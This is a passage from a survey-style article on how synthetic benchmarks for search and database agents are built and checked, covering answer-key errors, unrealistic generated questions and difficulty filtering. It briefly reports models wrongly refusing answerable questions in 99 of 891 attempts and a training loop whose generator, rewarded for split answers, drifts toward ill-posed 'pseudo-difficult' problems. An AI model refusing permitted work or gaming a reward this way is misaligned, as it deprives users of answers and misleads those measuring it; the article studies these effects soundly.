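These figures are less impressive than they look because the generator and the scorecard use the same table of targets. A high score shows that the generator hit its targets, but if an estimate is wrong, the data and the scorecard will both contain the same error. The team acknowledges this. Many of the companies are also too small for some checks. The final correlation score in the companion paper's version of the comparison uses only seven of the 23. In one company with 12 customers, the same correlation was 0.55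 with one random seed and −0.26 with another.

To guard against careless agents, the generator also adds near misses to the internal databases. These are records that meet all but one of a question's conditions. Simple programs that the team calls lazy solvers then try to answer each question while ignoring a condition or a table. If one of them gets a question right, the team revises it. This ensures that every condition matters, but it can also make the data less realistic. For example, if all 100 shipping firms were in the port, a lazy solver that ignored the city would be right, so the question would fail the check even though a real user might ask it.

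The benchmark's unanswerable questions go through a similar check. When the language model that designs an internal database proposes an unanswerable question, it must name the missing table or column, and a program confirms that the database lacks it. Two of the 12 questions that span several products also have no answer, including one about a customer-satisfaction score that no system stores.

For answerable questions, another program reads the facts back through the tools that agents use. This check caught an early question that linked calls to contacts through an identifier agents could not see, so no agent could have reached the stored answer, even though it was correct.

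Nine models each attempted the same 33 questions about one fictional financial-technology company three times. Accuracy ranged from 42.4% for GPT-5.4 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.8. With so few questions, only three of the 36 differences between pairs of models were statistically reliable. The models averaged 92.6% on simple filtering and 3.7% on questions that required several linked steps. In 99 of the 891 attempts, a model wrongly refused to answer, so the unanswerable questions help balance questions that reward always giving an answer.

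This comparison leaves out 26 candidate questions about documents and other unstructured files, so it provides little evidence about whether the generated documents make a fair test. The team also had no real company on which to check whether the models would rank in the same order.

### SynthCorp: records with a history

*SynthCorp*, published in November 2026, generates a company's history and keeps the records it produces. A developer describes a business and chooses the difficulties to include, such as redundant tables or rules that appear only in memos. A language model proposes types of event, from daily sales to a change of accounting policy, and the developer approves or edits them. The platform turns each type into a program made of 12 basic operations, places the events on a calendar and runs them in order. A hidden log records what each operation changed and why.

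The log is also the basis of the answer key. Every task has a reference query, a database query whose result is the stored answer. Several language models write candidate queries. When the queries differ, the models cite logged events to support their versions, and another model acts as judge. If the log supports two readings of a question, the models add wording to rule one out. An annotator who saw only the final tables would not have this log to check.

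The developers generated seven companies and 256 tasks and tested three models in four settings. The table gives the average percentage of tasks each model answered correctly.

| Setting | Gemma 4 26B-A4B | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database structure only | 33.3 | 41.9 | 54.6 |
| Structure and one retrieved document | 42.3 | 56.2 | 71.2 |
| Agent with search tools | 54.6 | 76.6 | 86.6 |
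| Agent with files and a command line | 47.1 | 77.7 | 88.8 |

Giving the model one document raised scores by 9 to 17 points, which is consistent with how much the documents reveal. Letting the model search repeatedly added another 12 to 20 points. Searching therefore helps on these tasks, even though many of the facts are easy to use once found.

The developers then examined failures in the last setting to separate agents' mistakes from problems with the answer key. In 56% of Claude Opus 5.5's failed runs and 61% of DeepSeek's, the agent had calculated the right values but presented them differently from the key, for example by giving names instead of ID numbers. Accepting these answers raises the two models' scores to 94% and 90%. On the three tasks that every model failed, 53 of the 54 failed runs had the right values. A developer who saw only the original scores might have thought those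 three tasks were the hardest in the benchmark.

The remaining failures were real errors. Some agents found one rule but missed a second in another document. Others used a partial or outdated table, or applied incomplete filters for dates and status.

The 90% to 94% agreement doesn't by itself show that the reference answers are correct, though the developers treat it as confirmation. One of their own examples is a question about how many of the retail chain's customers were in the bronze loyalty tier on 21 August. The first reference query counted 880, and so did Claude Opus 5.5 in all 12 of its runs. Both were wrong because an event on 26 August had moved some customers between tiers and overwritten the old values. The reviewing models used the log to find a historical table, which gave the correct answer of 826. Without the log, 880 would have stayed in the key, and Claude's answers would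 have appeared to confirm it.

The developers also compared their fictional bank with data from a real Czech bank that uses the same table layout. Some features were close, such as the share of transactions that fell on weekends, which was 28.3% in the generated data and 29.1% in the real data. But about 44% of the generated transactions would need a different type to match the real mix, and the busiest fifth of accounts made 29% of transactions, compared with 37% in the real data. In the generated data, 7.7% of daily balances disagreed with the transactions, while none did in the real data.

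*SynthCorp* argues that these differences matter little because its tasks are mostly about finding the right table and applying the right rule. This is reasonable for a question about which of two tables is current, but less convincing for one about the bank's busiest customer. If activity is spread too evenly, the leading customers almost tie, and an agent that misses one transaction may name the wrong customer. The platform produced uneven activity when the developers asked for it in a scenario, but a developer has to know to request it.

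### Fictional worlds

A benchmark can use an invented world instead of imitating a real company or website. *SearchGym* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes one built mainly to train search agents. A program creates about 3,600 linked fictional entities, including people, cities and organisations, and a language model then writes an encyclopedia-style page for each. Agents cannot answer from memory because the facts exist only in these pages, and searching them costs nothing.

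The developers also control whether an agent can find the answer. For every link between two entities, they run 15 search queries and keep the link only if at least five return the right page. A wrong answer is then more likely to result from an error by the agent than from a failure of the search engine. However, this filter also leaves the world with few of the obscure connections that make real searches fail.

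Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this world and tested it on the real web. They compared it with ASearcher, an agent of the same size trained on the live web. On GAIA, a set of questions for general-purpose assistants, the SearchGym model answered 42.7% correctly and ASearcher 38.8%, a difference of four questions out of 103. On xbench-DeepSearch, which has harder research questions, the scores were 49% and 32%. On both, a question counted as correct if any of four attempts succeeded.

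The skills transferred, but the fictional world only partly explains the SearchGym model's lead. The model was also trained on easy questions before hard ones, and it could choose which pages to open. Its GAIA score fell to 34.0% without the easy-to-hard ordering and to 35.9% without the choice of pages, both below ASearcher's score.

Even when training in a fictional world succeeds, scores there may not predict scores elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues set aside 642 questions as a benchmark, and on the simpler ones the SearchGym model scored 71.6%, against 24.5% for the web-trained ASearcher. That lead of 47 points shrank to 4 on GAIA and 17 on xbench-DeepSearch, even though the real tests allowed more attempts. Part of the difference is probably due to familiarity, since the 642 questions were new to the SearchGym model but drew on the same fictional world in which it had trained.

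## How generated questions differ from what is really asked

Even if a benchmark's records are realistic, the questions about them may not be. People ask questions because they lack the answer, but a model that writes test questions usually has the answer already. The lift firm's generator first chose Mill Court as the answer, then wrote a question asking which building with a four-day repair promise had waited longer than four days for a recalled door sensor. A manager at the firm would more likely ask, "Are we behind on anything because of those sensors?" The manager may not know the part number, may be wrong about the recall, and may lose interest in the delays after learning what the repairs cost.

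### Questions built backwards

A writer who starts from the answer has to hide it while making sure that nothing else fits, usually by combining clues. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), another test of search agents, calls BrowseComp's version of this method "inverted construction". People also write such questions when they work backwards from an answer. *K-BrowseComp* barred annotators from using language models to write its 300 human-verified questions, yet 140 of these consist of independent clues that point to one answer. The other 160 are chains, in which the agent needs one finding before it can look for the next.

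For *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected 24,069 conversations between people and search-enabled models on a public website. Users' prompts averaged 57.1 words, compared with 103.3 for BrowseComp questions. When users only wanted a fact, their prompts averaged 17.2 words. People write long requests mostly when they want something like an analysis or advice, and seldom to disguise a fact.

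The answer to a generated question also has to be easy to mark, so it tends to be a name, a date or a number. Only 19.3% of the prompts that Miroyan and colleagues collected were requests for a fact. Many of the others were requests for recommendations, explanations or summaries of several sources, which a short answer key cannot cover.

Questions built backward from their answers are also complete, because a missing detail could allow a second answer. *InteractComp* (2025) contrasts the complete questions in benchmarks like BrowseComp with the under-specified ones that people often ask. An agent can respond to a vague request by asking what the user means, stating an assumption and carrying on, or carrying on without noticing the problem. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) classifies agents' responses this way, but a benchmark with only complete questions cannot show which of these an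 agent would do.

Someone who already knows the facts is also unlikely to get them wrong in the question, but real users do. One search-engine query reproduced in *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) is "Where was the Titanic built Southampton", although the ship was built in Belfast. The same paper uses a set of 8,442 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and 2,200 of them (26%) contain a false assumption. The rate may be lower elsewhere, since the forum attracts people who are confused about something. A generator can insert false assumptions, but they may not resemble real mistakes. One synthetic set was made by swapping names in a database of facts, which produced a question about the year Anne Frank gave birth to Goethe.

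Finally, a benchmark question stays the same, while a person may add to a request or change it after seeing the first results. In *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, Tannenbaum (2026) studied 670 commercial conversations in which the user sent at least two messages. In 50.3% of them, an earlier message contained a kind of requirement, such as a budget or a location, that the last message did not repeat. In 17.9%, the last message introduced a new kind. Tannenbaum, who works for the AI-search company Aiso, detected these requirements by looking for particular words, so the figures do not distinguish a change of mind from a detail the user mentioned late. They also apply only to conversations with more than one user message, and just 22.4% of conversations in *Search Arena* went beyond one exchange.

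Developers can make generated questions sound more natural. *PQR* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly revises its instructions to a question generator and adds typing errors to the questions. Domain experts rated its product questions as more realistic than those from other generation methods. But the method is meant to find questions that make an agent fail, so the resulting set can sound like real shoppers without matching how often shoppers ask each kind of question.

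### Generated and real questions about one university

Kucia and Gawlik (2026), in *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, compared generated and real questions for a chatbot at a faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. They had Google's Gemini Notebook generate 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and documents, and collected 322 questions from 89 students by asking what they had recently needed to know. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words, while the students' questions, one of which was just "Timetable?", averaged 6.8.

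The mix of subjects also differed. Class schedules made up 27.0% of the students' questions but 8.3% of the generated ones. The academic calendar made up 7.5% of the students' questions and none of the generated ones, while thesis procedures came up five times as often in the generated questions as in the students'. Students keep needing the same few pages, but a generator that works through a collection page by page tends to spread its questions evenly across the collection.

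No single page answered 49% of the students' questions. Some needed live data or personal details, and others were too vague. Every generated question had a source page because the generator started from one. The students may have written more briefly in a survey than they would to a chatbot. Kucia and Gawlik also used the generator's default settings, so better instructions might have narrowed the gap.

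### Fourteen million search requests

Logs of real searches seem useful for deciding what a benchmark should ask. *Agentic Search in the Wild* (Ning, Long and colleagues, 2026) analysed 14.44 million requests that agents sent to DeepResearchGym, a search service for researchers, between June and December 2025. The log contains each query, its time and a few settings, but not the user's original question, the name of the model or the final answer.

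To group queries into sessions, the team had a language model label about 200,000 pairs of queries as belonging to the same task or different tasks, then trained a classifier on those labels. They started a new session whenever the classifier found no good match among the client's current sessions, or when more than ten minutes had passed. This produced 3.97 million sessions. About 48% had only one query, and of the rest, 90% had ten or fewer. An older study of human web searches found that 77.6% of sessions had one query, so agents keep searching more often than the people in that study did.

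GPT-5 nano then labelled about 112,600 of the sessions that had between two and ten queries. It classed 88.64% as fact-seeking, 7.41% as reasoning and 3.96% as how-to. The first figure is not directly comparable with the 19.3% in *Search Arena*, because Miroyan and colleagues classified what people typed, whereas GPT-5 nano labelled sessions from the agents' queries alone. An agent asked to recommend one of two heat pumps might look up the price, noise and efficiency of each, and the session would then look like fact-seeking. The 88.64% is therefore a poor estimate of the share of user requests that are simple look-ups, and it also leaves out sessions with a single query.

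Ning and colleagues also checked whether much of the traffic came from people running well-known benchmarks. They compared a million logged queries with the 3,765 questions in four benchmarks, including GAIA and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions. A model turned each query and question into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and they counted a query as a match if its cosine similarity to any benchmark question was at least 0.7, out of a maximum of 1. Only 3,741 queries, or 0.37%, matched.

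The log contains search queries, while the benchmarks contain whole questions, so a mismatch between them does not show that hardly anyone wants answers to the benchmark questions. An agent working on the bread question from BrowseComp might search for "Haldia Institute of Technology assistant professor", which has little in common with a question about culinary innovations. Later queries can move even further from the question because agents pick up words as they read. In the logs, an average of 54% of the new words in a query had already appeared in the session's search results.

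In commercial products, users' prompts are also usually longer than the agents' search queries. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied chats donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. Nearly 80% of prompts had more than 20 words, but almost all of the agents' queries had fewer than 15. When agents searched, they averaged from 1.8 queries per prompt (Claude) to 4.6 (Grok).

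This gap also makes the overlap figure a weaker check for benchmark traffic. An agent running GAIA would also split its questions into queries, and many of those could fall below 0.7. All the requests came from 558 client addresses, averaging about 26,000 each. Some addresses may serve many people, but such heavy use of a research service could also come from automated experiments. Either way, the agents are not a representative sample of the public.

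The 0.37% also has no baseline. A few thousand questions cover a tiny part of what people might ask, so even 3,765 real user questions could match less than 1% of the log. A better test would compare whole questions and check whether benchmark questions differ more from user questions than two separate sets of user questions differ from each other.

### How agents' queries differ from people's

*A Picture of Agentic Search* (Pezzuti, Frieder and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Agentic Search Queryset (ASQ). Unlike the logs, ASQ links each starting question to every query the agent sent. It also records the documents returned, the agent's written reasoning and its final answer. The team ran three small open agents on about 205,000 questions from existing datasets.

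About 16% of the starting questions contained spelling errors, compared with 5% of the agents' queries. Words such as "who" and "why" were 25–50% less common in the queries. The agents also used a narrower vocabulary, though some narrowing is unavoidable when several queries concern the same question. A developer who turned logged agent queries into test questions would get cleaner and more uniform wording than people write.

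The agents also revised their searches differently from people. In an older log of human searches, people most often started a new search, asked for more results or changed the query substantially. The agents tended to change the query substantially or return to an earlier one. One agent kept going for 186 rounds, while people usually give up after two or three attempts.

Pezzuti and colleagues acknowledge that ASQ cannot show how often people ask each kind of question, because the starting questions come from benchmarks. Findings from small agents may also not apply to larger ones. With the same search tools, the 7-billion-parameter agent averaged 1.36 searches per question on HotpotQA, a set of questions that combine several facts, while a 3-billion-parameter version averaged 0.05.

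The dataset is still useful for interpreting the 0.37%. Its code is public, so a researcher could run agents on GAIA and measure how often their queries reach 0.7 similarity with the question they are answering. If few do, low overlap in a log would be expected even from benchmark runs. ASQ's results suggest this may be the case. Queries from the same HotpotQA question had a word overlap of only 35%, compared with 83% for a set of open-ended research questions, so questions that combine several facts seem to produce less similar queries.

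### Seeds from the news and from users

Developers can try to make generated questions more relevant by starting from topics that people care about. *iAGENTBENCH* (Dammu, Roosta et al., 2026) takes its topics from GDELT, a database of world news coverage. Its scoring formula favours widely covered topics but penalises those that appear nearly every day, which are often too general. For each topic, the pipeline searches the web, extracts claims from the pages and groups them into themes. A model then writes a question whose answer requires at least two themes and a claim that connects them.

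The topics are current, but the questions still have the usual form of questions built backward from an answer. The prompt specifies a one-sentence question that sounds like a real user's and has a single answer, roughly a phrase of about 12 tokens. It excludes broad questions such as "What happened?" and any question whose answer depends on the reader's point of view. Three language models then check each question, including whether it sounds natural. Someone following a flood in the news might ask whether it is safe to travel, but this prompt would steer the generator towards asking what decision led to the evacuation.

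News coverage is also an imperfect measure of what people search for. Dammu and colleagues call it a proxy, but also write that the topics reflect what users were actively seeking. Bus timetables and opening hours rarely make the news, and the penalty for everyday topics could remove subjects that people ask about all year. They do not include this problem in the paper's list of limitations, which covers the cost of rebuilding the benchmark for each new period, mistakes by the models that write and check it, and the small range of agents and search tools tested.

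Starting from people's requests helps, but later steps can remove what made them realistic. *MiroEval* (2026) bases 65 of its 100 tasks on patterns in queries from an internal product test, rewritten to protect privacy, and generates the other 35 from web trends. *LifeSearch* (2026) starts with requests from hired crowd workers, then drops those with unclear aims or too little context, so its final test contains few of the vague requests that an agent would have to clarify.

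### How the mix of questions can reverse a ranking

An unrealistic mix of questions can change which agent ranks first. Suppose agent X answers 90% of look-ups and 40% of multi-step questions correctly, while agent Y answers 80% and 60%. On a benchmark with 10% look-ups, X scores 0.1 × 90 + 0.9 × 40 = 45, and Y scores 0.1 × 80 + 0.9 × 60 = 62. If 90% of real requests are look-ups, X scores 85 on them and Y scores 78.

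| Share of look-ups | Agent X | Agent Y |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 62 |
| 67% | 73 | 73 |
| 90% | 85 | 78 |

Neither agent has changed, and every answer in the answer key could be correct. A developer who chose Y because of its 17-point lead would get the worse agent for these users.

If the developer knows the real mix, reweighting can correct the score. For question types 1 to *k*, the formula is:

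reweighted score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₖaₖ

Each *w* is a question type's share of real requests, so the weights add up to 1, and each *a* is the agent's accuracy on that type in the benchmark. With weights of 0.9 for look-ups and 0.1 for multi-step questions, the formula gives 85 for X and 78 for Y.

Dammu and colleagues tested models on 500 questions from their own benchmark, iAgentBench, and 500 from SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of short factual questions, using a method in which the agent reviews its answer and tries again. Mistral Large 3 beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on SimpleQA by 82.0% to 71.6%, but lost on iAgentBench by 56.4% to 68.2%. If real requests were a mixture of only these two kinds, Mistral would be the better choice when more than about 53% of them were SimpleQA-style questions.

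Reweighting requires enough questions of every type. Suppose the benchmark in the X and Y example has 100 questions, ten of them look-ups. The standard error of X's accuracy on those ten is about 9.5 percentage points. Because look-ups have a weight of 0.9, this adds about 8.5 points of uncertainty to the reweighted score, more than X's 7-point lead. If the benchmark has no questions of some type, accuracy on that type is unknown and the formula can't be used without guessing it, as would happen with the academic calendar in the Warsaw study.

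The weights can also be wrong. A developer who used the 88.64% from the agent logs as the share of look-ups among user requests would favour X, but would favour Y if they used the 19.3% from *Search Arena*. Neither figure necessarily applies to the developer's own users.

Weighting the question types correctly is not enough if the generated questions of a type are easier or harder than the real ones. Kucia and Gawlik tested three ways of retrieving pages and measured how often the right page appeared among the first five results. Two of the methods match by meaning, and the third, a hybrid, also matches keywords. The results for students cover the 165 questions that had a source page.

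| Retrieval method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning only, in ChromaDB | 82.0% | 52.7% | 0.33 |
| Meaning only, in Qdrant | 84.9% | 54.5% | 1.57 |
| Hybrid, in Qdrant | 89.6% | 52.7% | 2.70 |

The gap between 54.5% and 52.7% is only three questions, so it is safer to conclude that the hybrid's lead disappeared than that the ranking reversed, as Kucia and Gawlik describe it. That is still enough to change the choice of method, because the hybrid takes eight times as long as the fastest one. Its keyword matching helped with long generated questions, but the students' much shorter questions contained few words to match.

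Changing the mix of subjects would not have closed the gap in scores, because scores were lower on the students' questions in six of the seven largest categories the two sets shared. A poor method can also look good when many questions need the same few pages. A program that ignored the question and always returned the five most requested pages would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, but only 23.3% on the generated ones.

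### Oversampling on purpose

A test does not have to match the mix of questions users ask. If one request in a thousand at the library concerns a patent, a random sample of 100 requests has about a 90% chance of containing none. The library may still want to know whether an agent can handle patents, especially if a mistake would be expensive, and the only practical way to find out is to make patent questions a much larger share of the test than they are of real requests. Hard questions can also show differences between agents that all do well on routine ones.

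Developers of backward-built questions can defend them on similar grounds. *SearchArt* (2026), which describes a system for training search agents, says that questions with deliberately obscured clues can differ substantially from daily needs, but that they are useful for testing how deeply an agent can search and whether it resists shortcuts. Kucia and Gawlik likewise recommend using generated questions to check that a system can find pages across a whole collection, alongside 50 to 100 real questions to test how it handles short and vague queries.

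This defence holds only if nobody reads the overall score as a measure of everyday performance. Y's 62 is a fair result on a test where 90% of the questions are multi-step, but it does not mean that Y will satisfy 62% of a library's visitors. Publishing the separate scores of 80 and 60, with the number of questions behind each, would let the library weight them to match the questions its visitors ask.

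## Difficulty tuning and wrong answer keys

Hard questions help separate strong agents, but language models often write easy ones. Developers usually try to correct this by giving each question to a solver, then revising or discarding it based on the result. This can also raise the proportion of wrong answers in the answer key, depending on which questions they keep.

### Valid questions can be too easy

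In *What Has Been Lost with Synthetic Evaluation?*, Gill, Ravichander and Marasović (2025) had GPT-4-Turbo write new versions of two human-written reading tests. In both tests, a model answers questions about Wikipedia passages. CondaQA covers negation, such as whether a man could still use his guitar after a fire destroyed nearly everything he owned except a guitar and a car. DROP covers quantities, such as how much more one painting sold for than another.

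The team first gave the model the human annotators' instructions, but few of the resulting questions were valid. They then wrote prompts that split the job into steps. For CondaQA, the model identified what the passage negated, reversed the negation, considered what followed, and then wrote a question. It produced eight questions per passage and checked them against the rules in further calls. The team kept the first one that passed. In samples of 100 or slightly more, one of the researchers judged 72.8% of the CondaQA questions and 88.7% of the DROP questions valid. The final DROP prompt had scored 100% on a trial sample of 16, so a small pilot can miss a fair number of faults.

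Sixteen language-processing researchers then compared generated questions with human-written ones. For CondaQA, they preferred the generated question in 11 pairs and the human-written one in 10. For DROP, the count was 8 to 6, and the remaining pairs were ties. They also rated the generated questions valid slightly more often, so a developer who relied on expert review would have had no reason to reject them.

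Gill and colleagues found the difference when they tested five models. They used only generated questions that one of the researchers had judged valid and that at least two of three paid annotators had answered the same way. DROP scores give partial credit for overlapping words, while CondaQA scores measure accuracy.

| Model | DROP, human | DROP, generated | CondaQA, human | CondaQA, generated |
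|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 59.3 | 81.8 | 76.7 | 79.7 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 84.8 | 69.8 | 84.1 |
| o3-mini | 74.3 | 90.9 | 72.4 | 83.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 50.5 | 74.6 | 81.0 | 81.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.9 | 75.8 | 70.7 | 76.3 |

All five models did better on the generated DROP questions, GPT-4-Turbo by 22.5 points and o3-mini by 16.6. Llama was the exception on CondaQA, where its accuracy hardly changed. A stricter measure counts a success only if the model answers the same question correctly for all four slightly different versions of a passage, and Llama's score on it fell from 51.2% to 36.4%.

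The models' ranking stayed the same on DROP but changed on CondaQA, where GPT-4o went from last to first. On the stricter measure, Llama went from first to last. The generated CondaQA set had only 59 questions and 44 complete groups of four, so some of these rankings depend on one or two answers.

The DROP gap is probably exaggerated too. The human-written questions in the comparison were unusually hard, because the team needed questions for which people had also written a more complex version. GPT-4o scored 61.7 on them but 83.1 on 1,000 ordinary DROP questions, close to its 84.8 on the generated ones. Gill and colleagues report this but could not fully explain it. These are also reading tests that supply the passage, and the models date from early 2025 or before.

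Newer studies also find that generated tests tend to be easier, but their results on rankings are more encouraging. In *Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora*, Majurski and Matuszek (2025) had 13 models generate questions from passages in 12 existing datasets. The models they tested scored slightly higher on the generated multiple-choice questions than on the human-written originals. GPT-4.1 mini wrote questions so easy that every model scored near 100%, possibly because it put too much detail into them. They compared rankings using a correlation that equals 1 when two tests place the models in the same order. For a mixed set of questions from five generators, it was 0.91 on multiple-choice questions but only 0.61 on open-ended ones, which are closer to what search agents face.

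In *SHELF*, Bommarito (2026) generated documents instead of questions. A simple program that sorts documents by subject scored 0.88 out of 1 on the generated collection, 0.51 on passages from Project Gutenberg's books and 0.56 on library catalogue records. The generated collection still ranked 24 models similarly to the other two, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.77. These studies make it likely that generated search questions have the same problem, but not certain, because none of them tested search agents.

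### SAGE: revising a question until it is hard enough

A model told to write hard questions may not do so. In *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments* (2025), GPT-4o wrote 385 programming problems that were supposed to be hard, then rated 384 of them as medium. Its ratings were also unreliable, since it rated most real hard problems as easy. A developer learns more about their questions' difficulty by having a solver try them.

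*SAGE* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) tunes question difficulty with a loop between a generator and a solver, both Gemini 2.5 Flash. The generator receives a random Wikipedia document and a target of three to seven searches, looks up related facts, and writes a question and answer. The solver, a search agent, then attempts the question four times. The question counts as correct if at least one attempt matches the stored answer, and as hard enough if the shortest successful attempt used at least the target number of searches. If the question fails either test, the generator receives the records of its own searches and the solver's and writes a new version, up to three times.

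In one example, the generator had to write a question that took the solver four searches to answer. It asked for the date of a book sale by the publisher Muktodhara that led to the Ekushey Book Fair. The solver found the answer in fewer than four searches. The generator then replaced the publisher's name with a description of its founder as someone who had set up a publishing house in Kolkata during the Bangladesh Liberation War. The answer was still 21 February 1972, but the solver now needed four searches to find it.

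Xu and colleagues compared this loop with simply generating a new question whenever one failed.

| Method | Correct | Correct and hard enough | Average searches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First version only | 71% | 18% | 3.3 |
| Up to three replacements | 84% | 47% | 4.8 |
| Up to three revisions with feedback | 87% | 50% | 4.9 |

Most of the improvement came from trying again, and the feedback added three percentage points to each figure. The revised questions took more searches, but the solver still succeeded in 79.5% of attempts at the correct questions after three revisions, compared with 87.4% before any.

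SAGE counts a question as correct if the solver once agreed with the generator, but this shows only that they agreed. Both are the same model, so they can make the same mistake. A correct question can also fail because the solver could not find the answer. When Xu and colleagues had Gemini classify the causes of disagreement in the first versions, it attributed 74% to the solver, 19% to the generator and 7% to ambiguous wording. SAGE discards all of these questions, which removes many wrong answers but also every sound question that is too hard for the solver.

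### How keeping failures concentrates errors

Other developers keep the questions that solvers fail. *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) describes Seal-0, a set of search questions chosen because the models used to build it scored close to zero. *KMMMU* (2026), a Korean test with images, started from 68,214 questions, removed any that at least one of four models answered correctly, and kept 3,466.

Removing the questions that a solver answers correctly can keep questions with wrong answer keys in the benchmark, because the solver's correct answers to them are marked wrong. Suppose a generator writes 1,000 questions, of which 50 have wrong stored answers. A solver answers 80% of the other 950 correctly, so the developer removes 760 of them and 190 remain. If the solver never gives the wrong stored answer, all 50 questions with wrong keys remain too. The benchmark now has 240 questions, and its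 error rate has risen from 5% to 50 ÷ 240, or about 21%.

If *e* is the original error rate and *a* is the solver's accuracy on sound questions, the new rate is:

error rate after filtering = e ÷ (e + (1 − e)(1 − a))

A better solver makes the filtered set worse, because it removes more of the sound questions.

| Solver's accuracy on sound questions | Sound questions left | Faulty questions left | Error rate |
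|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 90% | 95 | 50 | 34% |
| 95% | 47.5 | 50 | 51% |

With the 80% solver, an agent that answered every sound question correctly would score only 79% on the finished benchmark, so agents would seem to have plenty of room to improve.

An initial error rate of 5% is ordinary. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic language model, cites estimated error rates of at least 3.3% across ten standard test sets and 6.49% for MMLU, a widely used exam-style benchmark. The model's developers also audited 69,168 items in Arabic benchmarks and removed 5.3% of them. Generated questions may have a somewhat higher error rate. Majurski and Matuszek checked 120 by hand and found 9 (7.5%) faulty.

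*From Small to Large* (2026) found that suspect answer keys were concentrated among the medical exam questions that all twelve tested models got wrong. Claude Opus 5.5 audited 612 of the answer keys without knowing how the models had answered. It flagged none of the 60 sampled questions that all twelve got right, 60 of the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 65 of the 107 that all twelve got wrong. Because the auditor is also a model, it may have flagged some questions because it found them hard. Many of the flags were for ambiguity or a second defensible answer, not a plainly wrong key.

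Removing all 125 flagged questions raised each model's score on the full benchmark by only two or three points and left the ranking almost unchanged. But in a benchmark made only of the 107 unsolved questions, about 61% of the questions would be suspect.

Errors can build up further if the generator learns from the solver's failures. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Questioning the Questions*, studied R-Zero, a training method in which one model writes mathematics problems and earns the highest reward when another model's answers are evenly split. Answers can split because a problem is hard or because it is missing a condition. GPT-5.6 Sol judged 76.5% of the problems valid in the first round and 39.5% in the fifth. R-Zero then keeps only problems with moderate agreement among the answers, and 27.64% of those were valid. *RISE* (2026) describes a similar loop for questions about images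 and warns that rewarding difficulty alone can produce "pseudo-difficult" questions that are ill-posed or unanswerable.

To address this, Li and colleagues trained the solver to flag invalid problems, and penalised the generator when most of the solver's responses flagged a problem as invalid. Both studies concern training data, but a developer who repeatedly revises benchmark questions until a solver fails gives the generator much the same incentive.

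### Faults in search questions

A search question can be faulty even when its stored answer is a real fact that fits most of the clues. One common fault is a second valid answer. Generators often make questions harder by replacing names with vague descriptions, and *Marco DeepResearch* (2026) points out that this makes other answers more likely to fit. Questions written by people can have the same fault. *Bathys* (2026), a report on a search agent, cites a BrowseComp question whose stored answer is the actor Rishi Kapoor, although Matthew Modine also fits. The agent's developers accepted either name, so their score is not strictly comparable with one based on the official key.

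Misspelled names have also been found in the BrowseComp answer key. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) separates marking faults from ambiguous questions and wrong answer keys. In a marking fault, for example, a program may accept "4" but reject "4.00".

Other answers go out of date. If the lift firm's benchmark asked which building had the most recent door-sensor repair, the answer could change whenever a technician closed a ticket. Adding "as of 24 March 2025" would solve this if agents could still see the records from that day. A task on the live web can also fail because a site has changed. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 23 failed runs on AssistantBench, an open-web benchmark, and attributed five to broken tasks. The causes included search engines that no longer worked and tests meant to block automated visitors.

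A clue may also have no support on any page. *FineVerify* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined a BrowseComp question about an article that analyses *The Little Mermaid*. According to the question, the article's author had received an architecture award, the AIA Henry Adams Medal, but the medallist was a different person with the same name. Chen and colleagues found a similar case, involving a writer and an actor, in another BrowseComp question. *FineVerify* changed the clue to refer to "a person who shares the article author's name", which is accurate, but hardly anyone would ask such a question.

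### Evidence tracing, independent solving and rival answers

Zhao and colleagues found the medal problem with a method that splits a question into separate requirements, searches for evidence on each, and labels each requirement supported, not found or contradicted. If an agent gives the stored answer but some requirement has no support, a person reviews the question. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 114 of 118 cases for GPT-5 mini and 142 of 148 for Gemini 3 Flash.

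Every clue should be checked, because wrong answers can fit most of them. In a small sample of wrong answers from Gemini 3 Flash, the model still labelled 80.7% of the requirements as supported. *Glasseek* (2026) describes a way of generating search questions that similarly requires the cited page to support each clue.

Tracing the evidence for the stored answer can still miss a second valid one, such as Quay House in the lift question, so a developer has to search for rival answers. Marco DeepResearch's pipeline looks for other entities that meet every condition, and *LiveBrowseComp* has people check candidates collected from four models. Zhao and colleagues ran their agent repeatedly and traced the evidence for each different answer. The key to one e-sports question named Jin Air Green Wings as a player's former team, but he had also played for two others, so the researchers changed the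 key to accept any of the three.

They used both checks on 200 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, and human reviewers confirmed ten errors. The true error rate is at least 5%, because they reviewed only the questions that their method had flagged. If BrowseComp itself has a similar rate, wrong answers in the key could account for much of the 7.9% of questions that Kimi K3.1 Pro misses.

Independent solving means giving the question, without its answer, to agents that did not write it. *QuarkMedSearch* describes a strict version that keeps a question only if one model, over several attempts, and several other models all reach the stored answer. Repeated attempts reduce the effect of luck, and using different models reduces the effect of one model's gaps in knowledge. This filter also leaves only questions that every solver can answer.

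*REDSearcher* (2026) describes a looser pipeline, which keeps a question if at least one of several runs succeeds. It first drops questions that a model can answer without searching and questions whose stored answer does not appear in the summaries of the top 50 search results. Another check drops questions for which the agent finds a plausible alternative answer. People solved 47% of the remaining questions within 30 minutes, so the checks did not make the set trivial. But the top-50 rule probably removes some sound questions whose answers are hard to find.

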